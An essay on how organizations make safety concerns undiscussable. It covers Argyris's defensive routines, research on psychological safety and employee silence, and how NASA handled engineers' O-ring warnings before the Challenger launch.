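# Organizational Defensive Routines and the Discussion of Catastrophic Risk in Technology Companies

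## How organizations make a subject undiscussable

An organizational defensive routine is a habit or policy that spares people at work embarrassment or threat and so keeps them from finding and removing the cause. Chris Argyris (1923–2013), an American organizational scholar who taught at Yale and then Harvard, developed the idea over several decades, often with the philosopher Donald Schön. They wanted to know why capable people keep making errors that many of them can already see.

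A subject becomes undiscussable when people know about it, and may talk about it freely at lunch, but do not raise it where it could change a decision. This matters most where errors can kill. Companies that build spacecraft or airliners, or train advanced AI systems, make safety claims, which are statements that a product is safe enough for a given use, with supporting evidence. The people best placed to doubt such a claim usually work for the company that makes it. Voicing doubt can hurt them, because it may delay a launch, embarrass a colleague or anger whoever sets their pay.

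### What people say guides them, and what does

Argyris and Schön (1996), in *Organizational Learning II*, assume that people design their actions, mostly without noticing. A "theory of action" is a rule of the form "in situation S, to bring about C, do A", together with the values that make C worth having and the assumptions that make A seem likely to work. Everyone holds an espoused theory, which they give when asked to explain their actions, and a theory-in-use, which is the rule that fits their behavior. An observer has to infer the theory-in-use from that behavior, and because more than one rule may fit, each remains a hypothesis.

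People who act against their stated beliefs are not necessarily hypocrites. In one recorded case, a chief executive had told his managers to speak bluntly because the firm was in serious financial trouble. He believed in candor but did not notice when he avoided it himself. His own notes of a conversation about cost estimates show that he thought "What is wrong with him?" while saying that he could see how some costs might come down.

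Argyris and Schön report that almost everyone facing embarrassment or threat has the same theory-in-use, which they call Model I. Its four governing values are to achieve one's privately defined goal, to win rather than lose, to hide negative feelings, and to be rational, which here means treating the conversation as an objective discussion regardless of how people feel about it. People who hold these values plan in private, speak in abstractions that give nobody a fact to dispute, and withhold whatever might hurt. Each of these behaviors can pass for competence or kindness, but together they stop people from checking their beliefs about one another. For example, an employee who thinks the boss cannot bear bad news can test that belief only by delivering some.

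Model II is their alternative. Its governing values are valid information, free and informed choice, and enough commitment to the choice that people monitor how it turns out. A person acting on Model II still argues for a position, but shows the evidence for it and asks others to find faults in it. Argyris stressed that Model II is not the opposite of Model I, which would only mean politely refusing to direct anyone.

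The models matter because they affect learning. In single-loop learning, people change their methods but keep their values, as a thermostat switches the heating on and off to hold a fixed temperature. In double-loop learning, they reconsider the values themselves. An engineer who replaces a part that failed a test is doing single-loop learning, while one who asks why the launch date outranks the test plan is beginning double-loop learning. Argyris and Schön imagine a chief executive who discovers that every innovation in the company needs 275 sign-offs. The executive could correct the error by cutting the number, but could also investigate why it lasted by asking the managers how long they had known about the requirement and what kept them from questioning it. Argyris and Schön concede that new values are not always better, but people who cannot question their current values have no chance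 to find out.

### Four rules for a mixed message

On this account, defensive routines depend on a mixed message and on what people do to keep anyone from examining it. Argyris's "Skilled Incompetence" (*Harvard Business Review*, 1986) describes the pattern. Argyris and Schön set out its logic as four rules: send an inconsistent message; act as if it were consistent; make the inconsistency undiscussable; and make its undiscussability undiscussable too. Their example is a chief executive who urges everyone to innovate and take risks but also expects them to stay out of trouble.

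An invented example shows how each rule protects the one before it. A company sells software that shuts down chemical plants in an emergency. Eight weeks before a new version is due, a manager tells the test team to "be rigorous and hold the launch date". Soon afterwards, the emergency stop fails in three of 400 simulated runs, and finding the cause would take about ten weeks.

The team could have followed the manager's instruction to be rigorous and meet the launch date if the tests had gone well. After the failures, it cannot do both, and the wording leaves the team to decide which to drop. It also protects the manager from blame, who can point to the request for the date if the launch slips and to the request for rigor if a plant burns.

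Acting as if a contradictory message were consistent spares the manager from having to resolve it. If somebody pointed out the contradiction, the manager would have to choose between the two halves and answer for the choice. So the manager states both together, in an ordinary tone, and nobody asks which one takes priority. Argyris and Schön remark that executives rarely finish such a message by asking, "Do you find my message inconsistent and ambiguous?"

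A direct question would expose the pretense, so the inconsistency has to be undiscussable. Suppose the test lead asks what to do if rigor and the deadline conflict. The manager says, "I picked this team because you find a way," and moves to the next item. Nobody has forbidden the question, but it is now about the team's ability, and asking again would sound like admitting that the team lacks it.

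People could still reopen the matter by naming the taboo, for example by saying "we don't seem able to talk about the date". The fourth rule prevents this by making the taboo itself undiscussable. The manager ends each meeting with "my door is always open", and means it. Anyone who then says that the date is off limits contradicts how the manager sees their own character, which is much more serious than asking about a schedule.

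Defensive routines can persist without anyone scheming. People follow the rules skillfully and without thinking, and Argyris saw this as the problem, because people have no reason to examine a skill that works smoothly. If conscientious employees leave the routine alone, it spreads, and if they raise it, they are likely to get into trouble. The people who most want to be rid of it therefore end up keeping it in place.

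Argyris's main instrument for making this visible was a sheet of paper with a line down the middle. He asked managers to choose a problem that mattered to them and to write on the right what they and the other person had said, or would say. On the left went whatever they had thought and felt but kept back. The test lead's half of the conversation, still invented, might read like this:

| Thought and not said | Said |
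|---|---|
| Three failures in 400 is far too many for an emergency stop. | "We're seeing a few anomalies in the stop sequence." |
| She knows it needs ten weeks. She wants me to be the one who misses the date. | "We're looking at how the root-cause work fits the schedule." |
| If I ask her to choose, she'll decide I can't cope. | "It's tight, but the team is committed." |
| When this goes wrong, my name is on the test report. | "I'll log it as a known issue, with monitoring." |

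The right-hand column contains no outright lie. The first line of the left-hand column is a judgment about the test results that the manager needs to hear, but the next two are guesses about her motives that the test lead has never checked, so reading the whole column aloud would start a quarrel.

Argyris and Schön found the same mixture in a real case. The chief information officer of an electronics firm met his staff about costs, stayed calm, and privately thought that they were acting "like a bunch of babies". He explained afterwards that saying so would only have made things worse, and Argyris and Schön agreed. But when they asked some of the staff to guess what their boss had been thinking, the staff used almost his own words. Both sides had kept quiet about an opinion they both knew he held. The costs stayed high, and the company eventually fired him.

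Managers can soften written reports to their superiors in the same way. Argyris (1982), in *The Executive Mind and Double-Loop Learning*, mentions a company whose managers "rounded out" the sentences in their reports, partly to avoid upsetting top management and partly to protect themselves. The result was a multimillion-dollar error that closed major facilities. Lower-level managers had known about the error for several years.

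Robert Putnam, a consultant who wrote a book with Argyris, gives the clearest real example of the fourth rule in his Systems Thinker article *Unlocking Organizational Routines That Prevent Learning*. A company's divisions must send headquarters the most accurate forecast they can. They also want to be sure of beating it, so they overstate costs or understate revenue. Because this padding violates the requirement to be accurate, they have to hide it, and they have to hide that they are hiding it by acting as though there were nothing to hide. Headquarters staff know all this and press the divisions to remove the padding. The divisions remove a little, which convinces headquarters that pressure works and convinces the divisions to pad more next year. Managers at several other companies told Putnam that the same thing happened in theirs.

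Argyris and Schön report that, contrary to their expectation, defensive routines affect technical subjects too, even though technical claims can be tested. In one of their transcripts, a superior suspects that a subordinate is dodging responsibility for late software. The subordinate says that his group cannot test its debugger until another group has finished testing the compiler. The superior could have asked for a trial to settle this, but he thought the real problem was the subordinate's attitude. He could not bring himself to mention that, so they argued about disk space instead. The case is especially useful for anyone interested in safety claims, because it shows how a question that a test could settle may go unanswered when people argue about it in place of one they are unwilling to raise.

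### How far to trust the theory

The theory rests mostly on seminars and consulting work. In the best described exercise, Argyris gave 15 senior officers of a five-billion-dollar corporation a few sentences that an executive, Y, had used to tell an older colleague, X, that his work had fallen below standard. The officers judged Y to be blunt and unwilling to listen. Argyris then asked each of them to write down what he would say to Y. Five told Y directly that he had failed, and ten asked questions meant to lead him to a conclusion they had already reached. Both groups treated Y the way they had just told him not to treat X, and they did not see this until Argyris pointed it out. He reports the same result from 27 groups, slightly under 1,000 people in all. By 1996, Argyris and Schön were citing nearly 6,000 people and reporting that close to 99 percent used Model I in threatening situations.

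There are two reasons to discount these striking numbers. Smith's overview *Chris Argyris* (2013) points out that Argyris or his associates did the vast majority of the research. The two-column sheet also asks writers for thoughts they held back, so it is bound to turn some up. Beyond that, it can show only that writers miss the mismatch with their own advice and often cannot repair it when they try.

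It is also hard to say what would prove the theory wrong. Argyris told readers who tried the exercise not to worry about remembering the conversation accurately, because if the theory is correct, they can write only what fits their theory-in-use. A recording, a faulty memory and an invention would then count equally as evidence. An executive's denial that he behaves this way would not count against the theory either, because the theory predicts that people are unaware of it, and Argyris and Schön treat defensive reactions to their research as further data.

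They answer that they try to prove their propositions false, predict the effects of a way of speaking before observing them, and check whether different observers score a transcript alike. In the 1982 article, Argyris asked readers whose responses differed from his sample's to mail them in. Part of the theory is plainly testable, because it would be in doubt if untrained people facing a real threat regularly stated their criticism, gave the facts behind it and invited a rebuttal. But too few outsiders have checked how often people do this. The description of how people talk under threat seems well supported and familiar to most people who have worked in an office. It is much less certain that nearly everyone shares a single mental program that explains why they talk this way.

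If almost everyone uses Model I, as the 99 percent figure implies, then Model I cannot explain why engineers get a hearing in one company and not in another. The explanation must be something that varies, and the obvious candidates are who holds power and what people stand to lose by speaking up. Argyris's theory is underdeveloped on both. Smith objects that it treats good learning as something that happens where people keep politics to a minimum, although organizations may be thoroughly political. Other work on organizational learning is open to the same criticism. *Power, Mastery and Organisational Learning* opens with a 1998 remark by Easterby-Smith, Snell and Gherardi that the literature had not emphasized power.

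In strategy+business' *An Interview with Chris Argyris*, the interviewer brought up a subordinate who expects to lose his job if he contradicts the boss. Argyris replied that the man has not tested this belief, and that he would ask him, "What's the data that you should be fearful?" He said that people who answer "trust me, I know this guy" are using the logic that produced the claim to confirm it. Later, on how a superior and a subordinate should question each other's reasoning, he said that "power is not an issue here" and that what mattered was whether both could test what they claimed to know.

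This reply does not fully answer the concern about pay and dismissal. If the fear proves correct, the employee who tests it is punished, while everyone else learns the result without taking the risk. Employees also sometimes have evidence for the fear already. They remember what happened to the last person who objected, and Argyris and Schön write that employees can see promotions going to people who work around the defensive routines. Argyris acknowledged in the same interview that a subordinate who speaks up and meets an angry boss will not be candid again. This concedes most of the objection, because it makes the boss's power to punish part of what keeps subordinates silent. Later researchers studied the expectation of punishment through the concept of psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can take risks such as speaking up without being harmed.

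Still, Argyris argued that silence can outlast the penalty that first produced it, which anyone who puts faith in hotlines and open-door policies should take seriously. He told strategy+business about a large company where 200 rising managers complained to consultants that the firm rewarded people for covering up interpersonal difficulties. The company promoted some of them to report directly to an executive who wanted frankness and practiced it. In a meeting, Argyris told this executive that his presentation was not particularly compelling. During the break, one of the loudest advocates of openness took Argyris aside and reproached him for being inhumane to a man under stress. When Argyris asked, the manager agreed that nothing had stopped him from saying so in the meeting. This is one anecdote, and Argyris is its only source.

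Argyris's remedy was practice, and he thought that people could learn Model II in about the time it takes to learn a decent game of tennis. In the invented case, the test lead might say, "The stop failed in three of 400 runs. I think that rules out the date. What am I missing? If the date can't move, who decides to accept the failures?" A manager could make this easier by adding one sentence to the original instruction, "If these two conflict, bring it to me and I will choose." Argyris warned that people who learn such phrases to win are still in Model I, and that others will notice. The test lead would still have no protection from a manager who answers the question and then writes a bad review.

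### Silence, not seeing, and being overruled

Evidence that somebody worried before a product failed does not prove that the company silenced its doubters. Silence, strictly defined, means knowingly withholding a doubt, as the test lead does. In another company, the team might look at the same three failures and sincerely see nothing unusual, and so have no doubt to withhold. Perhaps the team has grown used to failures that did no harm, a drift that the sociologist Diane Vaughan named the normalization of deviance. In other cases, the doubt reaches a person with the authority to act, who understands it, weighs it and launches anyway. That decision may be reckless or right, but people did discuss the subject.

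Keeping silent about a danger, failing to see it, and overruling someone who raised it leave different traces. People who kept silent tend to have told someone, so their doubts turn up in private messages or later testimony. A team that did not see the danger sounds as confident in private as in public. If a decision-maker overruled a dissenter, the record should contain the objection and a reply that addresses its substance. *It's Time to Tackle Your Team's Undiscussables* (Toegel and Barsoux, 2019) notes that executives use "undiscussables" for views that people hold and choose not to air, as when engineers at the blood-testing company Theranos knew that their device did not work and could not say so. The article describes this gap between thinking and saying as only one of four, and traces some undiscussables to cognitive barriers.

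Real cases also change from one kind to another. The test lead in the invented example logged the failures as "a known issue, with monitoring". An engineer who reads that line after joining the team a year later will think somebody has dealt with the problem, so the danger that one person had doubts about but didn't raise is now one that nobody sees. A manager can also listen politely to an objection and record it as resolved without answering it, which makes it look in the written record as if the manager overruled it.

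Five questions help to tell these situations apart in an actual dispute, whether at NASA, Boeing, Facebook, OpenAI or Anthropic:

1. Who doubted the safety claim, and what did they know at the time? If nobody did, the trouble lay in what people could see.
2. Whom did they tell? A friend on the same team cannot delay a launch.
3. What happened to the safety claim? The company may have withdrawn it, narrowed it, defended it with reasons or simply repeated it.
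4. What happened to the person? Career costs include dismissal, a worse rating, exclusion from work, lost equity and damaged prospects elsewhere. Employer and employee often disagree about the cause, and both accounts count.
5. Could people discuss the failure to discuss? Someone would have had to ask, in front of those who made the decision, why the subject had not come up before, and get an answer. An outsider will find this the hardest of the five to settle, because a routine that works leaves little on paper. The best evidence is usually the treatment of a person who did ask.

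## What research shows about why employees stay silent

Argyris's theory does not explain why people speak up in one workplace and keep quiet in another. Later researchers started from these differences, comparing hospital wards and factory teams and asking office workers what they had decided not to tell their bosses, and why. Most of their findings concern everyday matters, such as a colleague's poor work or a flawed procedure.

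### What psychological safety means

Much of this research uses the idea of psychological safety. The Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson defined it in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999) as team members' shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking. An interpersonal risk is anything that might make a person look ignorant or disloyal, such as asking for help, admitting an error or telling the boss that the plan will fail. The term goes back to Edgar Schein and Warren Bennis, who wrote in 1965 about what people need before they can change. Edmondson treated psychological safety as a property of a team, which researchers can measure and compare across teams.

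Psychological safety is easy to confuse with trust. In *Psychological Safety*, Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017) describe trust as a person's willingness to give others the benefit of the doubt, and psychological safety as the belief that others will give it in return. The test lead in the invented example of the chemical-plant software might trust the manager's engineering judgment completely and still expect to suffer for questioning the launch date. The two are harder to separate in data, and Edmondson conceded that her 1999 results could not do so conclusively. Psychological safety also differs from closeness, because people in a close-knit team may avoid disagreeing for fear of spoiling that closeness.

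In a 2024 interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business, Edmondson described psychological safety as the belief that others expect and even welcome candor, and added that this belief does not make candor easy. She has spent years correcting people who take the term to mean comfort. Her 2018 book *The Fearless Organization* treats standards as a separate scale, so a safe team can be lax or demanding. If the invented test team were both safe and demanding, it would log every failure without fear and refuse to ship until it had met the limit on failures.

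### Why better wards reported more errors

Edmondson came to the subject through an unexpected result in her study of errors in giving drugs to patients on eight units in two hospitals, reported in Edmondson (1996), *Learning from Mistakes is Easier Said Than Done*. Detected errors were more frequent on units where staff rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly. She had expected units with better leadership and working relationships to have fewer errors. According to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*, the best units appeared to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst.

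To find out why, she had a second researcher interview and observe the staff, without telling him her findings or hypotheses. The units differed in how people treated mistakes. In one, a nurse said that the drugs were toxic, "so you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager". In another unit of the same hospital, a nurse said, "You get put on trial!" Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) reports that nurse managers in the more open units often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes, while those in the punitive units tended to wear business suits. The rate of detected errors rose almost linearly with a unit's openness.

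In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson argues that a detected error rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. She thinks willingness may matter more than the number of errors made where errors have serious consequences. The study covered only eight units and could not count undetected errors, so the open units may really have made more mistakes. But the interviews, conducted by someone who did not know what he was supposed to find, make her explanation the more likely one.

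Any company's safety record is ambiguous in the same way. Employees may raise few concerns because the product is sound or because they are afraid to speak up. An executive who rewards managers for reporting few concerns will receive few reports whether or not the product is sound.

### Fifty-one teams at a furniture company

In her 1999 study, Edmondson studied teams at an office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. She sat in on team meetings, interviewed members, and turned some of their remarks into survey statements. Her psychological safety scale has seven statements, including "It is safe to take a risk on this team" and "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you". Agreeing with the second lowers the score. She gave the survey to 496 people in 53 teams, and 427 people from 51 teams answered. Two or three managers who received each team's work rated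 that work separately.

Teammates tended to give similar answers in Edmondson's survey. About 39 percent of the variation in answers was between teams, which is a lot for a survey of this kind. If answers had varied as much within a team as across the whole company, Edmondson would have been measuring something about individuals, perhaps just their self-confidence.

Edmondson then looked at what she calls learning behavior, which includes asking for feedback, talking about errors and trying things out. Psychological safety accounted for 63 percent of the variation between teams in learning behavior when members reported it, but 35 percent when outside managers rated it. The lower figure deserves more weight, because team members supplied both measures behind the higher one. Teams that showed more learning behavior also received higher performance ratings. Once she allowed for learning behavior,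 psychological safety had no detectable further link with performance, which suggests that feeling safe helps performance only by encouraging learning behavior. The members' confidence in their team's ability added little.

*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* also describes a team that stained furniture parts. Its members had once answered criticism by looking for a fault to hold against the critic, but later they thanked anyone who pointed out a drip. When they were unsure of a part, they showed it to an outsider without saying what worried them, so that their concern would not influence the answer. A publications team scored well below two others on psychological safety, although all three had much the same design and resources. One of its members said that the leader did not want to know when things went badly.

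These data all come from one company at one time, so they cannot establish cause and effect. People may discuss errors because they feel safe, or they may come to feel safe because they discussed an error and nobody suffered for it. Edmondson proposed studying the second possibility next.

### What 136 samples add up to

In 2017, Frazier and colleagues pooled 136 independent samples covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. The table gives their main correlations with psychological safety, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. They corrected each correlation for unreliable measurement, which makes it somewhat larger than the raw figure.

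| Associated with psychological safety | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Learning behavior | .62 | .52 |
| Sharing information | .52 | .50 |
| Job satisfaction | .53 | .69 |
| Task performance | .43 | .29 |
| Voice | .31 | Too few studies |
| Creativity | .13 | .29 |

The row for voice matters most for safety claims, but its correlation of .31 is one of the weaker ones. Squaring it gives about 10 percent, so roughly nine-tenths of the variation in how much people speak up is associated with other factors. Voice is also defined narrowly here, as volunteering suggestions to improve the way people work, which is very different from telling an executive that the product might kill someone.

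Even these figures are probably too high. In 87 percent of the correlations, the same source supplied both measures, and someone who feels good about work may rate everything generously. Correlations were 27 percent higher in studies that took both measures from the same people at the same time than in studies that separated them. For individual task performance, the average correlation was .54 in published studies and .19 in unpublished ones, which suggests that weak results tend to go unpublished. The correlation with individual performance also fell from .40 to .07 when researchers used an objective measure instead of someone's opinion. That drop is weaker evidence of inflation than it appears, because the example Frazier and colleagues give of an objective measure is course performance, and they found no such gap among groups.

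Researchers have also criticized the scale itself. *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety* (Liu et al., 2024) examined 217 studies with data from more than 500,000 people. It rated Edmondson's scale, which 130 of the studies used, the least rigorous of five. The scale's statements were reasonably consistent with one another, but few researchers had checked whether a person who takes the survey twice gets a similar score, or whether the score predicts what it should. A good psychological safety score therefore doesn't show that a company's staff would contest a launch.

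### What people keep from the boss

Low psychological safety is only one possible reason for silence, and a survey about safety will not reveal the others. In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) asked why whole workforces withhold information about problems, and looked for causes in the organization rather than the individual. Some managers fear criticism and assume that employees are mostly self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is a sign of an unhealthy organization. These managers centralize decisions and give employees few ways to raise concerns. Employees see what happens to people who speak up, discuss it with each other, and come to believe that speaking up is dangerous, useless or both. Managers then hear few objections and can mistake silence for agreement.

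*Organizational silence* is a theoretical paper and reports no data. *Sounds of Silence*, an NYU Stern article on the same idea, cites an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers. Only 29 percent of first-level supervisors in the survey thought their organization encouraged people to express opinions openly.

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees who were studying part-time for an MBA. Thirty-four had at some point felt unable to raise an issue with a superior even though they thought it was important. The most common subject was the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, which 37.5 percent mentioned, while 35 percent had kept quiet about how the organization worked or how it was doing. A man at a nonprofit said he and his colleagues usually kept quiet in front of project directors about gaps in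 the research. One in five interviewees had withheld a concern about ethics or fairness.

They mentioned fears about their reputation and relationships more often than fears of retaliation. Thirty percent feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", and 27.5 percent feared damaging a relationship. Only 22.5 percent mentioned retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion. Twenty percent did not want to hurt or embarrass somebody else. Argyris would have expected a decent person to explain a defensive routine this way. The figures overlap because people could give several reasons.

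Milliken and colleagues explain how being labeled a troublemaker can harm an employee as much as being punished. Coworkers hear the employee's next question as an attempt to cause trouble, trust the employee less, and leave them out of discussions. The employee then finds it harder to get help with projects and does worse work, so at the next review a manager can honestly cite performance as the reason for denying a promotion. This damage to the employee's career builds up without anyone deciding to retaliate, which makes it difficult to prove and perhaps impossible to forbid.

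Twenty-six of the 34 also believed that colleagues knew about the problem and felt the same unease about raising it. Some had learned this caution firsthand, and others by watching what happened to others at work. One woman knew of a co-worker who had raised an issue with the boss and been told "you got what you deserved", and she never raised it herself.

Interviews with forty volunteers from one university's business classes cannot show how common silence is. The volunteers were fairly young, recalled past events from memory, and had signed up for a study about speaking to superiors. The interviews are more useful as a list of motives, and a single measure, such as a hotline or a promise not to retaliate, seems unlikely to address them all.

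### Rules that nobody has tested

Some employees stay silent without recalling any particular punishment. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) carried out four studies, beginning with interviews at a large corporation, where people held back even suggestions meant to help the company. Detert and Edmondson traced this silence to beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate, which employees take for granted and seldom check. In *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, Glassenberg (2012) describes such beliefs as lessons employees absorb over time from dealing with authority. A new hire may therefore bring them from a previous job, and a tolerant new boss may not know they exist.

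A reader's summary on the blog From the pages, *Implicit voice theories* (2012), names the five that Detert and Edmondson tested. Spelled out, they are roughly these:

- The boss will take criticism of a procedure or project as criticism of the boss, who probably designed it or feels attached to it.
- A person should not raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Nobody should go over the boss's head.
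- Nobody should embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up harms a career.

Together, these beliefs helped explain silence beyond what other known factors could. Only the last is about punishment itself, and people can act on these beliefs without feeling afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson's remark that unwillingness to speak is sometimes felt as "a sense of inappropriateness". An engineer who acts on the second belief may think of it as professional discipline.

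That second rule is awkward for anyone who works on rare or new dangers. The test lead had failures to report but no explanation for them. Someone who waits for solid data won't speak until after the launch. If the company applies the rule to doubts but not to the safety claim they question, it has in effect decided that its product is safe until an employee proves otherwise.

### Fear and futility

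A quarter of the employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed said they stayed silent because they thought speaking up would change nothing. Typical answers were "why bother" and "what would be the point?" Fear also keeps employees silent, and the same person may feel both fear and futility, but the two call for different remedies.

Milliken and colleagues compare the decision to a weighing of expected gains and losses, and a little notation shows why the distinction matters. Let *p* be the chance that raising a concern changes the decision, and *B* what that change is worth to the speaker. Let *q* be the chance of being punished for it, and *C* the cost of the punishment. A person who calculated in this way would speak when

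*p* × *B* > *q* × *C*.

A credible promise not to retaliate lowers *q* but does not change *p*. An employee who is sure that management settled the launch date months ago has a *p* of about zero, and will stay silent even if objecting would mean only an unpleasant half hour. To raise *p*, a company would have to show its staff cases in which somebody objected and the decision changed. People do not calculate this precisely, and Milliken and colleagues add that a frightened person recalls frightening examples more easily and so may overestimate *q*.

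Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, argued that voice and silence are not opposite ends of one scale, since a person can offer ideas every week and still withhold the most important one. They found that people's sense of their own influence was more closely related to how much they spoke up, while psychological safety was more closely related to how much they held back. This may partly explain why psychological safety correlates only modestly with voice. According to a summary by NYU Stern, Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan concluded from a laboratory experiment and two surveys that people who feel powerless are more likely to withhold concerns. This finding fits the distinction less neatly, because powerlessness could plausibly lower both psychological safety and people's sense of influence. People with little power are easy to punish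 and easy to ignore.

### How managers rate people who challenge them

Argyris asked a fearful subordinate what data supported the fear. Ethan Burris (2012), in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, provided some by studying how managers respond to employees who speak up. He distinguished challenging voice, which questions existing practices and presses for change, from supportive voice, which backs those practices or helps preserve them. Managers rated employees who challenged them as worse performers than those who offered support and were less inclined to endorse the challengers' ideas. They also saw the challengers as more threatening and less loyal.

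The belief that speaking up harms a career therefore has some basis. The penalty depends on what a person says, however, and people who speak up in support of current practice may benefit. A company could record many comments from employees, all of them welcome, and still discourage the objections that would stop a launch. Even without malice, a manager who feels threatened by an employee's challenge may sincerely judge that employee's work to be poor and say so in a performance review. If the employer and the former employee later disagree about whether performance or dissent led to the departure, both may be telling the truth as they see it.

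Burris's finding also shows a limit of psychological safety. If staff feel safe speaking up but their managers give lower ratings to people who challenge them, the staff are mistaken, and a program that makes them feel safer encourages them to take a risk that the company has not removed. Edmondson and Michaela Kerrissey acknowledge part of this in *What People Get Wrong About Psychological Safety* (2025), where they list job security among the things people wrongly think psychological safety guarantees.

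### Whether people can feel too safe

Some critics think psychological safety can do harm. Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli (2023), in *The Limits of Psychological Safety*, found that at high levels, further increases in psychological safety were associated with worse performance on routine tasks, though less so where people held one another accountable. Frazier and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Pearsall and Ellis in which teams whose members judged right and wrong mainly by results were more likely to cheat when psychological safety was high. One possible reason is that people who feel safe admitting errors also feel safe suggesting dishonest acts.

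Edmondson usually answers that psychological safety is not comfort and does not compete with high standards. This is right by definition, but it does not explain the critics' evidence, because they measured psychological safety with surveys too. Somebody who agrees that it is safe to take a risk on the team may mean that colleagues welcome hard questions, or that nobody minds much what anyone does. If the scale cannot tell these apart, high scores will sometimes come from slack teams. Edmondson gave a better answer in her 1999 article, where she wrote that learning behavior takes time and may reduce efficiency in highly routine, repetitive work. On that view, Eldor and colleagues have found a limit she had already described, and it does not apply to work on new and dangerous technology, which is far from routine.

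The surveys all measure people at one moment, so they cannot separate cause from effect. Recent research has begun to address this weakness. Bransby, Kerrissey and Edmondson (2025), in *Paradise Lost (and Restored?)*, followed psychological safety over time and found that newcomers start with a good deal of it and then lose it. Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2025) ran a randomized trial, *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*. Such a trial can show whether a change in management makes people feel safer. Testing whether those people then speak up about something that could make the company lose a product is a separate and much harder task.

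### From ordinary offices to catastrophic risk

None of the surveys measures how well an organization detects rare, catastrophic dangers. The respondents were furniture salespeople, nurses and finance workers, and there are reasons to expect the results to apply only partly to catastrophic risk in technology companies.

A drug error often shows within hours, so the nurse who reported it can see that the report helped. An engineer who warns of a disaster with a one in a thousand chance will almost certainly see nothing happen, whether or not the warning was correct, and colleagues may remember it as a false alarm. The stakes *B* are enormous for the public, which should make speaking up worthwhile even with a slim chance of being heard. But most of that benefit goes to strangers who will never know about it, while the engineer personally bears the consequences *C*, and soon.

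Psychological safety also varies within an organization. Edmondson found large differences between wards of the same hospital and attributed them to particular doctors and nurse managers. A small team of safety researchers could argue freely among themselves and still have no safe way to contradict the executives who approve a release. The team could nonetheless score very highly on a psychological safety survey, because the survey's statements are about the team.

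*Safety Voice and Safety Listening During Aviation Accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) analyzed what crews said on cockpit voice recordings, which are more direct evidence of behavior in a catastrophe than questionnaires. In nearly all of the accidents, somebody had spoken up about the danger, so silence was seldom the whole problem. The outcome also depended a good deal on whether the person at the controls listened. Because the recordings cover only flights that ended badly, they cannot show how many crashes a timely objection prevented.

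## Challenger and Columbia: how NASA handled engineers' doubts

On the evening of January 27, 1986, rocket engineers advised NASA not to launch the space shuttle Challenger the next morning because the weather would be too cold. NASA launched it anyway, and it broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to investigate the accident. Its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reprints so much sworn testimony that a reader can follow the argument over the launch's safety almost minute by minute.

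### The joint and its O-rings

Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the two solid rocket boosters that helped lift each shuttle. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work. Each booster had a steel case in several sections, which workers stacked near the launch pad. The sections met at what engineers called field joints, where a tongue on one section fit into a groove on the next. Two rubber O-rings ran around each joint to keep the burning gas inside, with putty to shield them from the heat.

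An O-ring had to move to seal. At ignition, rising pressure pushed the primary ring into the gap between the metal parts. If it failed, the secondary ring was supposed to do the same job. But a 1977 test showed that the pressure also bent the metal parts apart, widening the gap just as the rings had to seal it. In August 1985, Thiokol's Brian Russell told Marshall that the secondary ring would seal during the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, was less likely to seal during the next 160, and had only a slight chance of sealing after that.

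Cold makes this worse, because cold rubber is stiff and springs back slowly. According to the Rogers Commission, Thiokol engineers squeezed a ring between two plates and then pulled the plates apart at about the speed of the joint. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

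### How damage became acceptable

The designers had expected no hot gas to reach the O-rings. After the 1977 test, engineers at Marshall called the joint unacceptable. Their branch chief sent a memo in January 1978 warning of a catastrophic failure, and another a year later. The Rogers Commission found no reply to the second memo.

In November 1981, the second shuttle flight came back with 0.053 inches burned out of a primary O-ring. Engineers then calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most. In the laboratory, a damaged ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing, which left a margin of about 5 percent. Later tests raised the tolerable loss to 0.125 inches.

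Diane Vaughan named this drift the normalization of deviance. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), written after NASA lost a second shuttle, compares NASA's engineering experience to an elastic waistband that stretched to hold ever larger deviations. When a shuttle landed safely despite a damaged ring, NASA treated the damage as evidence that the shuttle could fly with damaged rings.

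In June 1985, Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from a booster that had flown in April. The primary O-ring had lost 0.171 inches and had never sealed, and the secondary had begun to burn. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which barred shuttle flights until NASA fixed the problem or justified flying with it. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row, and the officials above him did not know it existed.

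Several Thiokol engineers were alarmed by now. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, wrote to Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, on July 31. He warned that the same failure in a field joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order" and asked for a team to work on the problem. Lund set one up, but it got little support. In October, Robert Ebeling, a manager whose staff included members of the team, opened a progress report with the word "HELP!" Ebeling thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors until the joint was fixed. When a commissioner asked whether he had said so, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

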